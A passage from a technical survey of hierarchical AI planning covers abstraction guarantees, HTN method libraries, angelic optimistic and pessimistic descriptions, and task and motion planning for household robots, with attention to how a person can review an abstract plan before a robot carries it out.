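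Phung and colleagues' programs solved 61 of 210 test problems, while the best standard method solved 75. The whole gap comes from an elevator domain, where the programs solved four problems and the standard method solved 20. In the other six domains, the programs solved 57 problems to the standard method's 55, and their estimates were usually faster to compute.

Other recent work also keeps the guarantee while changing how planners obtain estimates. *A Formalism for Optimal Search with Dynamic Heuristics (Extended Version)* (2025) proves that A* can still find an optimal plan when it refines its abstractions during the search, provided it re-evaluates states as the estimates improve. In *LeanPlan* (2026), a language model writes the estimating function, along with a machine-checkable proof that it is admissible. The proof applies to the compiled function that A* runs.

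### Refinable plans and short plans

Bäckström and Jonsson prove that even the strongest form of guaranteed refinement does not imply admissible estimates, or the reverse. Suppose roads lead from town 1 to town 2, from 2 to 3, and directly from 1 to 3, but the abstract map omits the direct road. Every route on the map can be followed in reality, so refinement always works. But the map puts town 3 two roads from town 1, when it is really one road away. If there are no real roads, the same map never overestimates a distance, yet none of its routes can be followed. Bäckström and Jonsson explain that refinement is "defined without any metrics", so a guarantee that a plan can be refined does not rule out a shorter one.

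Bäckström and Jonsson's general 2012 framework extends the point to a wider range of methods. It describes an abstraction by two mappings between the original problem and the abstract one, one for states and one for actions. They use it to distinguish a method's inherent properties from those that depend on the particular problem. One method they model removes redundant actions. In its looser version, the planner may delete an action whenever the remaining actions can achieve the same result, even if that takes more steps. Every plan in the reduced problem is already a concrete plan, so refinement can't fail, but the deletions may have removed all the short plans.

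Something similar happens in robotics. *SLAP* (Liu, Li and Eysenbach, 2025) gave a simulated robot arm skills such as picking up and placing objects. The robot's planner found the shortest plan it could build from those skills, and it succeeded on every test task. In one environment, the robot had to place a block where a tower of obstacles stood, so it dismantled the tower piece by piece, which took 245.8 time steps on average. The robot then learned shortcuts between the planner's abstract states. One was to pick up the block and knock the tower aside, which cut the average to 79.2. Across four environments, the shortcuts shortened plans by about a third to nearly three-quarters.

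Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the learned behaviour can be less predictable than the original skills. Someone who had approved "clear the space, then place the block" might well prefer the original skills, even though they are slower.

Some systems that learn their own hierarchies still refine plans from the top down. In *H-JEPA* (2026), which plans from images, the top level chooses the coarse actions whose predicted end state is closest to the goal, and each lower level plans towards subgoals set by the level above. The top level's objective has no separate term for the work its choice will create for the lower levels.

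A guarantee about length would have to limit how many steps refinement can add. Bäckström and Jonsson suggest requiring that each abstract step can be refined into at most m steps. The limit would need to be low, because a plan that doubles in length at each of ten levels grows about a thousandfold. *Realizable Abstractions* (2025) provides a similar guarantee about value for agents that learn from rewards. If the agent carries out each abstract action to within stated tolerances, the value it obtains differs from the value predicted by the abstract plan by no more than a proven amount.

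### Approving a plan of unknown length

Suppose a person approves the plan "turn on switch 18, then switch 19" for the 20-switch problem. Under the poor ordering, the downward refinement property ensures that the planner can carry out this plan, and ordered monotonicity ensures that it turns on each of these two switches exactly once, but the planner still produces 2,046 steps. The same plan also has a 38-step refinement, which turns on the lower switches in a better order. If the person had approved "switch 19, then switch 18" instead, 20 steps would have been enough. The person can't tell from the abstract plans which order is better, because those plans leave out the lower switches.

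The person could approve the plan on the condition that it takes at most 30 steps. This protects them from the long execution but removes the guarantee that the planner can carry out what they approved. Turning on switch 18 before switch 19 takes at least 38 steps, so the planner would have to propose a different plan, even though the problem has a solution within the limit.

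## High-level actions described by the states they can reach

The abstract plans so far have left out facts, such as whether a door is open or how the lower switches are set. A plan can also leave open how a step will be done. "Get the truck to C" might stand for one direct drive or a tour of several places. Such a step is called a high-level action, and someone approving the plan can learn little from its name alone about what the truck will do or what else might change.

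### A library of permitted methods

In hierarchical task network (HTN) planning, the planner receives operators and a library of methods. Each method is a sequence of operators, high-level actions or both that may replace a particular high-level action. The planner starts with a task such as "get to C" and keeps replacing high-level actions until only operators remain. The resulting plan is a solution if each operator's preconditions hold when it is applied and the plan ends in a goal state. *Hierarchical Planning for Mobile Manipulation* (Wolfe, Marthi and Russell) traces hierarchical planning back to work by Tate in 1977.

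Olz, Biundo and Bercher (2021), in *Revealing Hidden Preconditions and Effects of Compound HTN Planning Tasks*, use the example of a truck that delivers packages to three locations, A, B and C. Their library has four methods for "get to C":

- drive from A to C
- drive from B to C
- get to A, then drive from A to C
- get to B, then drive from B to C

"Get to A" and "get to B" have similar methods, so the planner can send the truck round in circles any number of times before it drives to C. Twelve methods and six drive actions therefore allow infinitely many concrete plans.

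The library still limits those plans directly. ABSTRIPS can insert any operator that helps when it restores a precondition, but in HTN planning, a sequence that reaches the goal is a solution only if the methods generate it. Suppose a robot has an operator "force", which opens a door and switches off the burglar alarm. If its owner reads the library and finds that no method for any of the robot's tasks contains "force", the owner knows that the robot will never force a door, whatever its goal is and however its planner searches. None of the hierarchies in the earlier sections gives that assurance. But if the library is missing a method, the planner may fail at a job that the robot could have done.

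The library doesn't state what a high-level action achieves. In the standard form of HTN planning, only operators have preconditions and effects. "Get to C" is just a label, and an author could mistakenly give it a method that ends at A. The language used in the 2020 and 2023 international planning competitions follows this form. Other formalisms let the author declare preconditions and effects for high-level actions too. *More than a Name?*, by Bercher, Höller and colleagues, discusses legality criteria, which require each method to implement the declared meaning of the action it replaces. The library's author usually has to write these declarations by hand and make sure they are right.

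### Inferring what a high-level action does

A program can instead work out the effects from the methods. Suppose the robot is in room 1 with the door closed and the alarm on, and "enter room 2" has two methods, "open, go" and "force, go". Both leave the robot in room 2 with the door open, so Olz and colleagues would call these guaranteed effects. "Alarm off" is only a possible effect, because whether it happens depends on the method.

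A list of an action's possible effects can mislead because two of them may never occur together. If "go to a bedroom" can take the robot to room 3 or room 4, the list includes both, but the robot can't be in both at once.

Exact inference is as hard as planning itself. To find out whether the alarm can end up off, the program has to check whether the methods allow a plan with "alarm off" as its goal. To confirm that "door open" is guaranteed, it has to prove that no permitted plan ends with the door closed. Olz and colleagues show that these questions are PSPACE-complete if the library limits how methods can refer back to themselves. Without such limits they are EXPTIME-complete, so the worst cases take exponential time. Both results assume that each method puts its steps in a fixed order. If methods can leave the order open and refer back to themselves freely, no algorithm can decide in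 every case whether a plan exists.

Olz and colleagues therefore also give a fast approximation, which ignores the operators' preconditions and so counts sequences that the robot could never execute. Because these extra sequences can only add possible effects and remove guaranteed ones, the approximation may list too many possible effects and too few guaranteed ones, but never the reverse. For each fact, the program deletes every operator that doesn't change it, then finds which of the remaining operators could come last, since the last change determines the fact's final value. This takes polynomial time even when methods refer back to themselves, a case earlier procedures could not handle.

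In *An Extensive Empirical Evaluation of Inferring Preconditions and Effects of Compound Tasks*, Olz, Lodemann and colleagues (2025) compared the fast method with exact inference on 26 competition domains, using only the first problem in nearly all of them. They allowed exact inference up to 15 days per problem. It still ran out of time on two domains and left some questions unanswered on several others, partly because most planners are poor at proving that a problem has no solution. Where the results could be compared, the fast method found every precondition of the high-level actions, every guaranteed effect that makes a fact false, and about 64 percent of those that make a fact true. A planner that used this information to look ahead won all the fixed-order tracks of the 2023 competition.

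*Addendum to: Summary Information for Reasoning About Hierarchical Plans* (de Silva, Sardina and Padgham, 2017) describes how to derive summaries of preconditions and effects from a hierarchy and use them with an ordinary planner, which then builds abstract plans out of high-level actions.

### When the planner makes the choice

A planner can go wrong by relying on either kind of effect. With only the guaranteed effects, it would never choose "enter room 2" to switch off the alarm, even though forcing the door would do that. If it relied on all the possible effects at once, it could plan for a robot that is in two bedrooms at the same time.

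Marthi, Russell and Wolfe (2007), in *Angelic Semantics for High-Level Actions*, describe a high-level action by its reachable set, which contains every state in which some way of carrying it out can end. For "enter room 2", the set has one state with the alarm on and one with it off. The planner hasn't yet settled which of these will result, but it controls the outcome. A high-level plan therefore succeeds if its reachable set contains at least one goal state, because the planner can then pick a refinement that leads to that state. The semantics is called "angelic" because the planner makes this choice in the plan's favor. Under "demonic" semantics, an adversary makes the choice.

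Wolfe explains in *Hierarchical Methods for Optimal Long-Term Planning* that the purpose of describing high-level actions by their reachable states is to identify whether a high-level plan works without first considering how to carry it out. Exact reachable sets are usually too hard to compute, so Marthi and colleagues approximate them with an optimistic description, which contains every reachable state and perhaps some unreachable ones, and a pessimistic description, which contains only reachable states but may omit some.

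A standard version of the search keeps a queue of plans, starting with a single top-level action, and repeats these steps:

1. Take the first plan in the queue and compute its optimistic set. If this doesn't touch the goal, discard the plan, because no refinement of it can succeed.
2. If the plan consists entirely of operators, return it. Its reachable set is exact, so it has just passed the final test.
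3. Otherwise, compute the pessimistic set. If this touches the goal, commit to the plan and drop all the others.
4. If neither test settles the matter, pick one high-level action in the plan, replace it with each of its methods in turn, and add the resulting plans to the end of the queue.

### One plan and four goals

Suppose the robot starts in room 1 with the door closed and the alarm on. The alarm now has a "reset" operator, which turns it back on and applies only when it is off. The high-level plan is "enter room 2, close up".

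| High-level action | Methods | Optimistic description | Pessimistic description |
|---|---|---|---|
| enter room 2 | "open, go" or "force, go" | robot in room 2; door and alarm in any condition | robot in room 2, door open, alarm as before |
| close up | "close" or "close, reset" | robot where it was; door and alarm in any condition | if the door was open, it is now closed; robot and alarm as before |

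If we write a state as the robot's room, the door and the alarm, the starting state is 1-closed-on. After "enter room 2", the exact reachable set is {2-open-on, 2-open-off}. From 2-open-on, "close up" can lead only to 2-closed-on, since "reset" doesn't apply when the alarm is already on. From 2-open-off, it can lead to 2-closed-off or, with a reset, to 2-closed-on. The exact reachable set of the whole plan is therefore {2-closed-on, 2-closed-off}.

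The planner doesn't have access to this set. Combining the optimistic descriptions gives {2-open-on, 2-open-off, 2-closed-on, 2-closed-off}, which includes two states that the plan can't end in. The pessimistic descriptions give only {2-closed-on}. The goal determines whether the planner commits to the plan, rejects it or searches further.

| Goal | Optimistic set touches it | Pessimistic set touches it | Decision |
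|---|---|---|---|
| in room 2, door closed | yes | yes | commit |
| in room 1 | no | no | reject |
| in room 2, door closed, alarm off | yes | no | refine |
| in room 2, door open | yes | no | refine |

With the first goal, the planner commits to a high-level plan before it has chosen any operators. It then picks an end state that is in the pessimistic set and satisfies the goal, here 2-closed-on, and works backwards. "Close up" can certainly reach that state from 2-open-on, and "enter room 2" can certainly reach 2-open-on from the start. This leaves two small, separate problems, which the planner solves with "open, go" and "close". If the library contains recursive methods, a further check keeps the planner from repeatedly committing to the same action without getting closer to a concrete plan.

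For the third goal, the planner replaces "enter room 2" with each of its methods. "Open, go, close up" is still undecided, because the loose description of "close up" allows the alarm to end up off. The planner puts that plan's refinements at the back of the queue and turns to "force, go, close up". The first two operators lead to 2-open-off, and the pessimistic description of "close up" then gives 2-closed-off, so the planner commits to this plan.

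The fourth goal is impossible, because every method for "close up" closes the door. The optimistic description is too loose to rule it out, so the planner refines the plan into all four concrete sequences. None of them ends with the door open, so the queue runs empty and the planner reports failure. Loose descriptions slow the planner down but do not lead to a wrong answer.

An undecided result is no evidence either way. One exercise in *Planning and Acting in the Real World* concerns a plan whose optimistic set contains every goal state. The plan could still fail, because every goal state in the set could be unreachable.

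### Why both refinement properties hold

Earlier hierarchies had to be tested for the downward refinement property (DRP), and many failed. Here it follows from what counts as a solution, provided that the descriptions are correct. For a state s and a high-level action h, let R(s, h) be the reachable set, P(s, h) the pessimistic set and O(s, h) the optimistic set. The descriptions are correct if, for every s and h,

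P(s, h) ⊆ R(s, h) ⊆ O(s, h).

If a plan consists of two high-level actions, h₁ followed by h₂, and its pessimistic set contains a goal state g, then some state s₁ is in P(s₀, h₁), where s₀ is the starting state, and g is in P(s₁, h₂). Because pessimistic sets contain only reachable states, some way of carrying out h₁ leads from s₀ to s₁, and some way of carrying out h₂ leads from s₁ to g. Together these form a concrete plan that refines the abstract one and reaches the goal. The same argument works for any number of steps. The planner can therefore safely commit to such a plan and never has to backtrack across levels.

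To show the upward solution property, suppose a concrete plan reaches g. Its first part carries out h₁ and ends in s₁, and the rest carries out h₂. Then s₁ is in R(s₀, h₁) and so in O(s₀, h₁), and g is in R(s₁, h₂) and so in O(s₁, h₂). The optimistic set of the abstract plan therefore contains g, so the planner will not reject the abstract plan.

With exact descriptions, a single test gives both properties, because the reachable set overlaps the goal if and only if some refinement succeeds. With approximate descriptions, each test gives only one of them. Every plan that passes the pessimistic test has a working refinement, but the test rejects some plans that also have one, as happened with the third goal. The optimistic test accepts every plan that has a working refinement, but it also accepts some that have none, as with the fourth.

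This guarantee covers only concrete plans that the library permits, and it makes writing correct descriptions the difficult part instead of the search. If a pessimistic description includes an unreachable state, the planner may commit to a plan it can't carry out. Olz, Lodemann and colleagues point out that Marthi, Russell and Wolfe presented no procedure for creating or verifying descriptions.

The fast inference of effects can fill part of this gap. Because its approximation errs in a known direction, the states that agree with an action's guaranteed effects and differ from the starting state only by its possible effects include every reachable state. This set is therefore a correct optimistic description. The method doesn't provide pessimistic descriptions in the same way, because it counts sequences that the robot can't execute and doesn't establish which possible effects can occur together.

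### Adding costs

Marthi, Russell and Wolfe (2008), in *Angelic Hierarchical Planning*, extend the descriptions to include costs. An optimistic description also gives a lower bound on the cost of reaching each state, and a pessimistic description gives an upper bound. If one plan certainly has a refinement that costs 20 or less, and every refinement of another costs at least 38, the planner can discard the second plan without refining it.

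These are the step counts for the two abstract plans in the 20-switch problem, and a person could use the same bounds to choose between the plans. But the upper bound applies only to the shortest refinement, so the person would also need to know that the planner will look for that one.

Marthi and colleagues' Angelic Hierarchical A* (AHA*) uses such bounds to find the lowest-cost plan that the library allows. Wolfe, Marthi and Russell's slides, *Decomposed Hierarchical Planning*, include a results table comparing AHA* with three other planners. SAHTN also uses a library and stores solutions to subproblems for reuse, but has no optimistic or pessimistic descriptions. DASH-A* combines stored solutions with angelic bounds. LAMA plans without a library.

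They ran these planners in two discrete worlds. In "nav switch", an agent crosses a grid where horizontal and vertical steps have different costs, and at certain squares it can swap the two costs. In the other, a robot moves objects between four tables on a 20-by-20 grid. The table gives the median time in seconds over five random problems of each size. A dash means the slides report no result.

| Problem | Steps in best plan | LAMA | SAHTN | AHA* | DASH-A* |
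|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nav switch, 20 × 20 | 40 | – | 1.46 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Nav switch, 100 × 100 | 202 | – | 14.53 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Nav switch, 500 × 500 | 1,003 | – | 71.04 | 1.74 | 2.09 |
| Moving 1 object | 38 | 1.80 | 45.73 | 3.45 | 0.64 |
| Moving 2 objects | 53 | 28.52 | 178.24 | 8.01 | 2.13 |
| Moving 3 objects | 72 | 382.02 | 656.80 | 51.04 | 8.02 |
| Moving 4 objects | 101 | – | – | 258.14 | 21.83 |

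On the largest grid, AHA* was about 40 times as fast as SAHTN. With three objects to move, DASH-A* was about 80 times as fast as SAHTN and nearly 50 times as fast as LAMA. AHA* was slower than DASH-A* in that world because it treats each combination of choices separately, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. With three objects, AHA* evaluated 40,752 descriptions, while DASH-A* evaluated 1,505.

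The bounds help only if they are reasonably tight. In a continuous version of the object-moving task, where the optimistic bounds were weak, AHA* took 235.28 seconds to plan for three objects, while SAHTN, which used no bounds, took 17.76 seconds.

These planners used only the optimistic descriptions, so the times reflect how quickly they could discard bad plans, and they could not commit early to a good one. Wolfe and colleagues note on the slides that pessimistic descriptions are potentially much more interesting, because they let a planner commit to provably correct abstract plans. In their earlier summary, they credit both pruning and commitment for the speed of angelic planners on nav-switch problems.

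### The reviewer's question

A planner needs only one refinement that reaches the goal, but a reviewer checking for harm must consider every refinement. Let R be the plan's reachable set, G the set of goal states and B the set of states the reviewer considers bad. The planner must determine whether R intersects G, and the reviewer whether R intersects B. The same two descriptions are relevant to both questions but lead to different conclusions.

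| Result of the test | Planner, testing against the goal | Reviewer, testing against bad states |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic set doesn't touch it | no refinement works, so reject the plan | no refinement ends badly |
| Pessimistic set touches it | some refinement works, so commit | some refinement ends badly, so object |
| Neither | refine and test again | ask for more detail |

For a reviewer, the optimistic description is therefore the cautious one to use, because it includes every state in which the robot could end up. The pessimistic description justifies the planner's commitment, but it can falsely reassure a reviewer because it may omit some of these states. For "enter room 2, close up", it contains only 2-closed-on, where the alarm is on, but "force, go, close" also carries out the plan and ends with the alarm off.

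The search described above would finish with the alarm on, because it picks its end state from the pessimistic set before it fills in the details. A planner that looked for the lowest-cost refinement might not, if forcing the door had a lower cost than opening it. The reviewer can rule this out by adding "alarm on" to the goal. The planner then has to choose a refinement that ends with the alarm on, and the pessimistic set still guarantees that one exists.

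Research on planning under uncertainty also distinguishes what holds for some outcomes from what holds for all of them. *Answer Set Planning Under Action Costs* (2011) calls a plan optimistic if at least one possible course of events leads to the goal, and secure if every course does and the agent never gets stuck along the way. *OBDD-based Universal Planning for Synchronized Agents in Non-Deterministic Domains* (2011) separates optimistic from strong planning in a similar way. In both papers, the uncertainty comes from the world, so the possibility of a good outcome doesn't make a plan safe. Angelic semantics can assume a favorable outcome because the planner makes the choice and is searching for a way to reach the goal. But the search doesn't steer away from a bad state if the goal permits it and reaching it has no higher action cost. To rule out such states, the reviewer has to allow for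 any choice the planner could make, just as with uncertainty that comes from the world.

If the planner asks for approval only after the plan has passed the pessimistic test, it will never have to abandon the approved plan for lack of a refinement. The reviewer may approve a plan that turns out to be impossible if the planner asks while the plan is still undecided.

### States on the way

A reachable set contains only the states in which a plan can end. Suppose the reviewer adds "alarm on" to the goal. The plan "force, go, close, reset" satisfies the new goal, although the house has no working alarm from the first step until the last. Even an exact description of the end states would omit this gap.

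The reviewer can also check the reachable set after each high-level action. This works here because the set after "enter room 2" includes 2-open-off. But if the method for entering were "force, go, reset", the alarm would turn off and back on within a single high-level action, and it would be on in every set the reviewer checked. To be certain of catching this, the reviewer would have to read the concrete plan and check the result of each operator.

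One solution is for the modeler to add a fact, "the alarm has been off", which "force" makes true and no operator makes false. Any plan that switches off the alarm then ends in a state that contains this fact, even if the robot resets the alarm immediately. If an optimistic description includes no such states, it rules out every plan that switches off the alarm.

Olz, Lodemann and colleagues also use "mentioned" effects, which are all the effects of every operator that could appear in any refinement of a high-level action. These allow a cruder check that needs no new facts. If none of the operators switches off the alarm, it can't be switched off at any point while the robot carries out the action. The list of possible effects isn't enough for this check, because it leaves out changes that a later operator always reverses.

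High-level actions can also restrict the whole path. *Admissible Abstractions for Near-optimal Task and Motion Planning* (Vega-Brown and Roy, 2018) defines an abstract operator as a set of concrete plans that all meet some constraint. One operator in the paper contains every path that stays inside region 2 and ends in region 3. Refining an operator can only narrow the set, so every refinement obeys the original constraint. A person who approves a sequence of such operators knows which regions the robot will pass through, though not its exact path within them.

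Vega-Brown and Roy also require that every concrete plan in an operator remain in at least one of its refinements, and that the cost bounds be correct. Under these two conditions, the planner can refine and discard plans without losing the best one. With abstractions of this kind, they found near-optimal paths in problems with 10¹³ states.

A simpler option for the alarm's owner is to delete "force, go" from the library. The robot can then never switch off the alarm while entering room 2, even for a moment, and the owner doesn't need to examine any reachable sets. But if the door is locked, so that "open" doesn't apply, the planner will have no way to get the robot into the room.

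## Household robots: plans that fail on geometry

A robot tidying a kitchen has to decide which object to move next and how to move its arm without hitting anything. In task and motion planning, a task planner chooses the objects and actions, such as "put the bottle on the tray", and a motion planner looks for a collision-free path for the arm and base. The task planner works with literals, while the motion planner works with exact positions and joint angles. Shakey, an early mobile robot, first made a task plan from rough facts, such as which rooms connect, and worked out the movements only as it carried out each step. Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2012) write in *Integrated Robot Task and Motion Planning in the Now* that this division into two stages "has generally proved unworkable".

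### Two bottles and one grasp

In *Combined Task and Motion Planning for Mobile Manipulation* (2010), Wolfe, Marthi and Russell describe how a task planner that lacks geometric information may put step b before step a, even though every way of doing b blocks the only feasible grasp for a.

Suppose bottle A stands at the back of a shelf, where the robot can grasp it only from the front. The robot must move A to a tray and bottle B to a narrow strip at the front of the shelf. At the task level, "move B, move A" and "move A, move B" are both correct plans. But wherever the robot puts B on the strip, B blocks the arm from reaching A, so the first plan has no refinement. The second plan works. Under Wolfe and colleagues' library of methods, the robot can't fix the first plan by taking B off the strip again, because it moves only objects that have not yet reached their goals.

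The downward refinement property (DRP) fails here, as it did with the locked door, because the problem has a solution but a correct abstract plan has no refinement. With the locked door, the lower level had a literal for the door's status, and HIGHPOINT could reorder or merge levels to bring it in earlier. Here the task planner has no literal for "the way to A is clear". Whether the way is clear depends on the positions of both bottles and the robot's base, the shape of the arm and the path the hand takes.

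Listing in advance every fact about which objects obstruct which paths is impractical. *Combined Task and Motion Planning Through an Extensible Planner-Independent Interface Layer*, by Srivastava, Fang and colleagues, considers a flat world with five objects, ten sample points along each axis and only simple paths. The task planner would need nearly 50,000 such facts. For one arm and the base of a PR2, a two-armed robot on wheels, it would need about 10¹¹.

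Treating the missing geometry as chance doesn't solve the problem either. Srivastava, Russell and Pinto, in *Metaphysics of Planning Domain Descriptions*, describe a robot that empties a dishwasher. If its model records only where each dish is, the best plan in that model may have the robot reach for a plate while a spatula blocks every path to it. The modeller could add a probability that the pick-up fails, but would then have to describe everything that might follow, including all the ways broken dishes could scatter across the kitchen.

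### Acting first and relying on a way back

Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, in *Hierarchical Task and Motion Planning in the Now*, let the robot start before it knows whether the whole plan will work. It commits to an abstract plan, works out the first step in detail and carries it out. Then it looks at the result and plans the next step from there. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez try to choose serializable steps, meaning that however the robot carries out one step, it can still carry out the later ones.

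In one example, the robot must wash object A and put it in a storage room. The abstract plan is "wash A, put A in storage". Objects B and C block the way to A, and C also blocks B, so the robot moves C, then B, and then takes A to the washer. After the wash, it picks up A and finds D in its path. It puts A down, moves D and picks A up again. The job takes 13 steps, but the planner never makes a plan longer than four. A cleaning and tidying job in a six-room house took 65 steps, with no plan longer than seven.

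If the steps turn out not to be serializable, the planner plans again without abstraction. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez prove that the robot will eventually reach any goal that was reachable at the start, provided that its model of the basic actions is complete and correct and it can always undo what it has done. Each time the planner goes down a level, it considers more preconditions, so it must eventually plan with all of them. By then the robot may have done something unhelpful, but it can still reach the goal from wherever it is. The proof doesn't fully cover their implementation, which tries only a few of the infinitely many possible positions and paths.

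With the two bottles, the robot might put B on the strip, discover that it can't reach A, and take B away again. This wastes a little time, but if the robot had glued B to the shelf, it would be stuck. The method also gives people no complete concrete plan to inspect before the robot starts moving. Someone who approved "wash A, put A in storage" would only find out afterwards where the robot had put B, C and D.

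Early commitment works better in some layouts than in others. *Hybrid Declarative-Imperative Representations for Hybrid Discrete-Continuous Decision-Making* (Mao, Tenenbaum and colleagues) compares three tasks in which a robot drags obstacles aside to reach a point. In the easy task, the robot can clear the whole path and then follow it. In the medium one, it has to clear each stretch just before crossing it. In the hard one, it must move an obstacle at the beginning to get through the last stretch later, so a robot that clears the stretches in order fails. The paper's programming language lets the programmer specify which choices the planner may settle immediately and which it must keep open.

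### Telling the task planner what was in the way

Srivastava and colleagues add the missing facts as they are needed. Their task planner uses placeholders such as "a grasping pose for A", and a program between the task planner and the motion planner tries actual positions for each placeholder. If the motion planner finds no path for any of them, the program picks one failed attempt, checks which objects the arm would hit, and passes the task planner a fact such as "B obstructs A". The task planner can then plan to move B.

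The system keeps the part of the plan that came before the failure. For the two bottles it could therefore return "move B to the strip, take B off, move A, put B back", even though starting with A would be simpler. But it revises the plan before the robot moves, so a person could review it and see why it changed.

Srivastava and colleagues prove that the system finds a solution if one exists among the positions it can generate. The proof assumes that the robot can't get into a dead end, that every call to the motion planner finishes, and that actions can remove obstructions but never create them. Putting an object down on a crowded table breaks the last assumption. They tested the system on that task anyway, with 100 random problems for each number of objects and a ten-minute limit per problem.

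| Objects on the table | Problems solved | Average time when solved |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 100% | 32 seconds |
| 20 | 94% | 57 seconds |
| 25 | 90% | 69 seconds |
| 30 | 84% | 77 seconds |
| 35 | 67% | 71 seconds |
| 40 | 63% | 68 seconds |

Many motion planners sample random positions, and *Learning Motion Feasibility from Point Clouds in Cluttered Environments* (2026) points out that these planners can't prove that no path exists. If they don't find one, they usually keep searching until they run out of time. "B obstructs A" may therefore mean only that the search was too short. A robot's report that it can't carry out an approved plan is uncertain for the same reason.

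### Searching every level together

Wolfe and colleagues check the geometry before committing to a task plan. Their library of methods goes down to individual arm and base movements, for which the program calls a motion planner. For each high-level action, their planner SAHTN computes the reachable set and an optimal way to reach each state in it. In the bottle problem, "move B" leads to various positions on the strip, but "move A" is impossible from all of them. SAHTN therefore drops that order and returns "move A, move B".

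SAHTN can often reuse its stored solutions, because the best way to reach for a bottle depends only on the base, the arm, the bottle and whatever is nearby. In tests with up to six objects, it was the only algorithm to solve the largest problems within ten minutes. Wolfe and colleagues discarded and reran two runs in which unlucky sampling had left no solution. A real PR2 robot also carried out a four-object plan.

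SAHTN returns the optimal plan among those its library and samples allow, but a better plan may exist outside them. The library allows no plans in which the robot puts an object down in a temporary place, so SAHTN can't solve problems that require this.

Vega-Brown and Roy see this as a weakness of many approaches, whose guarantees hold only relative to the given abstraction. They avoid it by requiring that refinement lose no concrete plan and that the cost bounds be correct. The planner then finds the best plan that its basic movements allow, even if nobody wrote a method for it.

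Vega-Brown and Roy tested this on a puzzle in which a robot must cross a floor blocked by doors, each of which opens when the robot presses a particular switch. With six doors, the switches can be pressed in 720 different orders. Their planner first ignores collisions to find out which switches it needs. It then calculates the shortest network of links between them. The real route is never shorter than this network, so the planner can safely discard an order if this lower bound is too high. It solved puzzles with up to 32 doors, while none of the other algorithms they tried could handle more than ten. Its routes were at most twice the minimum length.

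Correct bounds were not enough to make the search fast. On a navigation problem without doors, the original angelic algorithm considered 25,770 plans and took nearly four times as long as a search without abstraction, which considered 11,807. It kept examining plans that moved back and forth between neighbouring regions, because this appeared to add almost no cost. Vega-Brown and Roy's version, which postpones such plans, considered 706 plans in total and found an equally good path in about a tenth of the time of the search without abstraction.

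### Building the symbols from the robot's skills

In all these systems, a person chooses the literals for the task level. Konidaris (2015), in *Constructing Abstraction Hierarchies Using a Skill-Symbol Loop*, derives them from the robot's skills. For each skill, the program creates one symbol for the states where the skill can start and others to describe where it can end. One skill can follow another if it can start in every state where the other might end.

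For the two bottles, "move A" can start only when the path to A is clear, so this condition automatically gets a symbol. "Move B" always leaves that path blocked, so "move B, move A" is no longer a correct abstract plan. Konidaris's hierarchies have the downward refinement property (DRP) because every abstract action is a skill the robot can already carry out.

The test would reject "move B, move A" even if the strip were wide enough for some positions of B to leave the way clear, because the robot might put B in a position that blocks it. The planner can therefore miss a good abstract plan, but someone who approves a plan that passes knows it will work wherever each skill ends.

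The robot can then combine its skills into larger ones and derive new symbols for them. Konidaris illustrates this with a taxi that carries a passenger around a grid with four depots. The full problem has 650 states. It has 20 states when the taxi has skills for driving to each depot, and four when it has skills for taking the passenger to each depot. Konidaris designed these skills by hand. The table compares planning times in milliseconds.

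| Request | States at the level used | With the hierarchy | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| take the passenger to the red depot | 4 | less than 1 | 1,423 |
| also leave the taxi at the yellow depot | 20 | 11 | 1,767 |
| take the passenger to a square with no depot | 650 | 1,343 | 1,315 |

The hierarchy doesn't help with the last request because neither upper level can express it. The request about the taxi needs the 20-state level because the four-state level omits the taxi's position.

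Newer systems learn symbols from experience, which weakens the guarantee. *Bilevel Planning with Learned Symbolic Abstractions from Interaction Data* (2026) reports that learned symbols often miss geometric constraints even when their transition probabilities are accurate, so its planner predicts the physical result of each plan before execution and searches at the detailed level if no abstract plan works. In *Recover, Discover, Plan* (Li, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), a robot learns to recover from failures and then invents new literals that explain them, which lets the task planner represent facts it previously couldn't. The method outperformed strong baselines by more than 50 percent across four simulated domains.

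### Language models as task planners

A language model can write a sensible list of steps for a household job without checking whether the robot's arm can reach the objects involved. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) compares Text2Motion, which checks the geometry of a language model's plan, with methods that don't. Those methods completed many of the subgoals but very rarely the whole task. A robot can make progress for several steps before an early choice, such as where it put an object, makes a later step impossible.

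*Lang2Manip* (2025) measured the two kinds of error separately. In 20 trials, the robot completed 85 percent of its tasks. In 10 percent of trials, the language model's symbolic plan had errors such as missing arguments or steps in an inconsistent order. Motion planning failed in 8 percent of cases. The paper concludes that symbolic errors cause most of the failures, but it also attributes most of the failures to unreachable grasps or to the model's mistakes about positions. Three failed trials are too few to show which kind of error matters more.

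*VRBench* (2026) tested nine leading vision-language models on specifying the whole path of a robot's gripper. Task-level checks missed major feasibility problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made the most progress on the tasks as described, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 produced the plans that best suited the robot. Someone comparing only the written steps could therefore prefer the plan that the robot was less able to carry out. The scores measure plan quality, not success rates, because a good low-level controller can sometimes compensate for a poor path.

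Some systems send geometric failures back to the model, as Srivastava and colleagues sent them to a task planner. In *Grounded Vision-Language Interpreter for Long-Horizon Bimanual Task and Motion Planning* (2025), the motion planner returns the failed action and the reason it failed. The model then adds a constraint, for example that one arm can't reach the knife in its holder, and the task planner replans.

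In *Using VLM Reasoning to Constrain Task and Motion Planning*, Yan, Mengdibayev and colleagues (2025) have a vision-language model predict such constraints from images before planning starts. They describe the problem as poor "downward refinability". In three test domains, their method drastically reduced planning time and in some cases eliminated refinement failures. If a person approves the plan after this step, the robot is less likely to have to replace it. But a wrongly predicted constraint could rule out the only plan that works.

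## Checking an abstraction by proof: a travel-booking example

Konidaris derives a robot's symbols from its skills, so his two levels fit by construction. A high-level model that an engineer writes by hand may not fit the level below. Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance define what it means for such a model to fit in *Abstraction in Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2017), and give a fuller account, with a way to prove the fit, in *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2024).

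The framework has a low-level model, a high-level model and a refinement mapping between them. Each model lists the starting facts and the preconditions and effects of its actions. The mapping links each high-level action to a low-level program that carries it out, and each high-level fact to the low-level condition that makes it true. A program can contain tests, loops and free choices, so one high-level action may have many possible runs.

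### From four operators to two actions

In *An Incremental Method for Synthesizing Action Theory Abstractions* (2026), Banihashemi, Lespérance and Mancanelli work through the example of an agent that books travel. Its low-level model has four operators.

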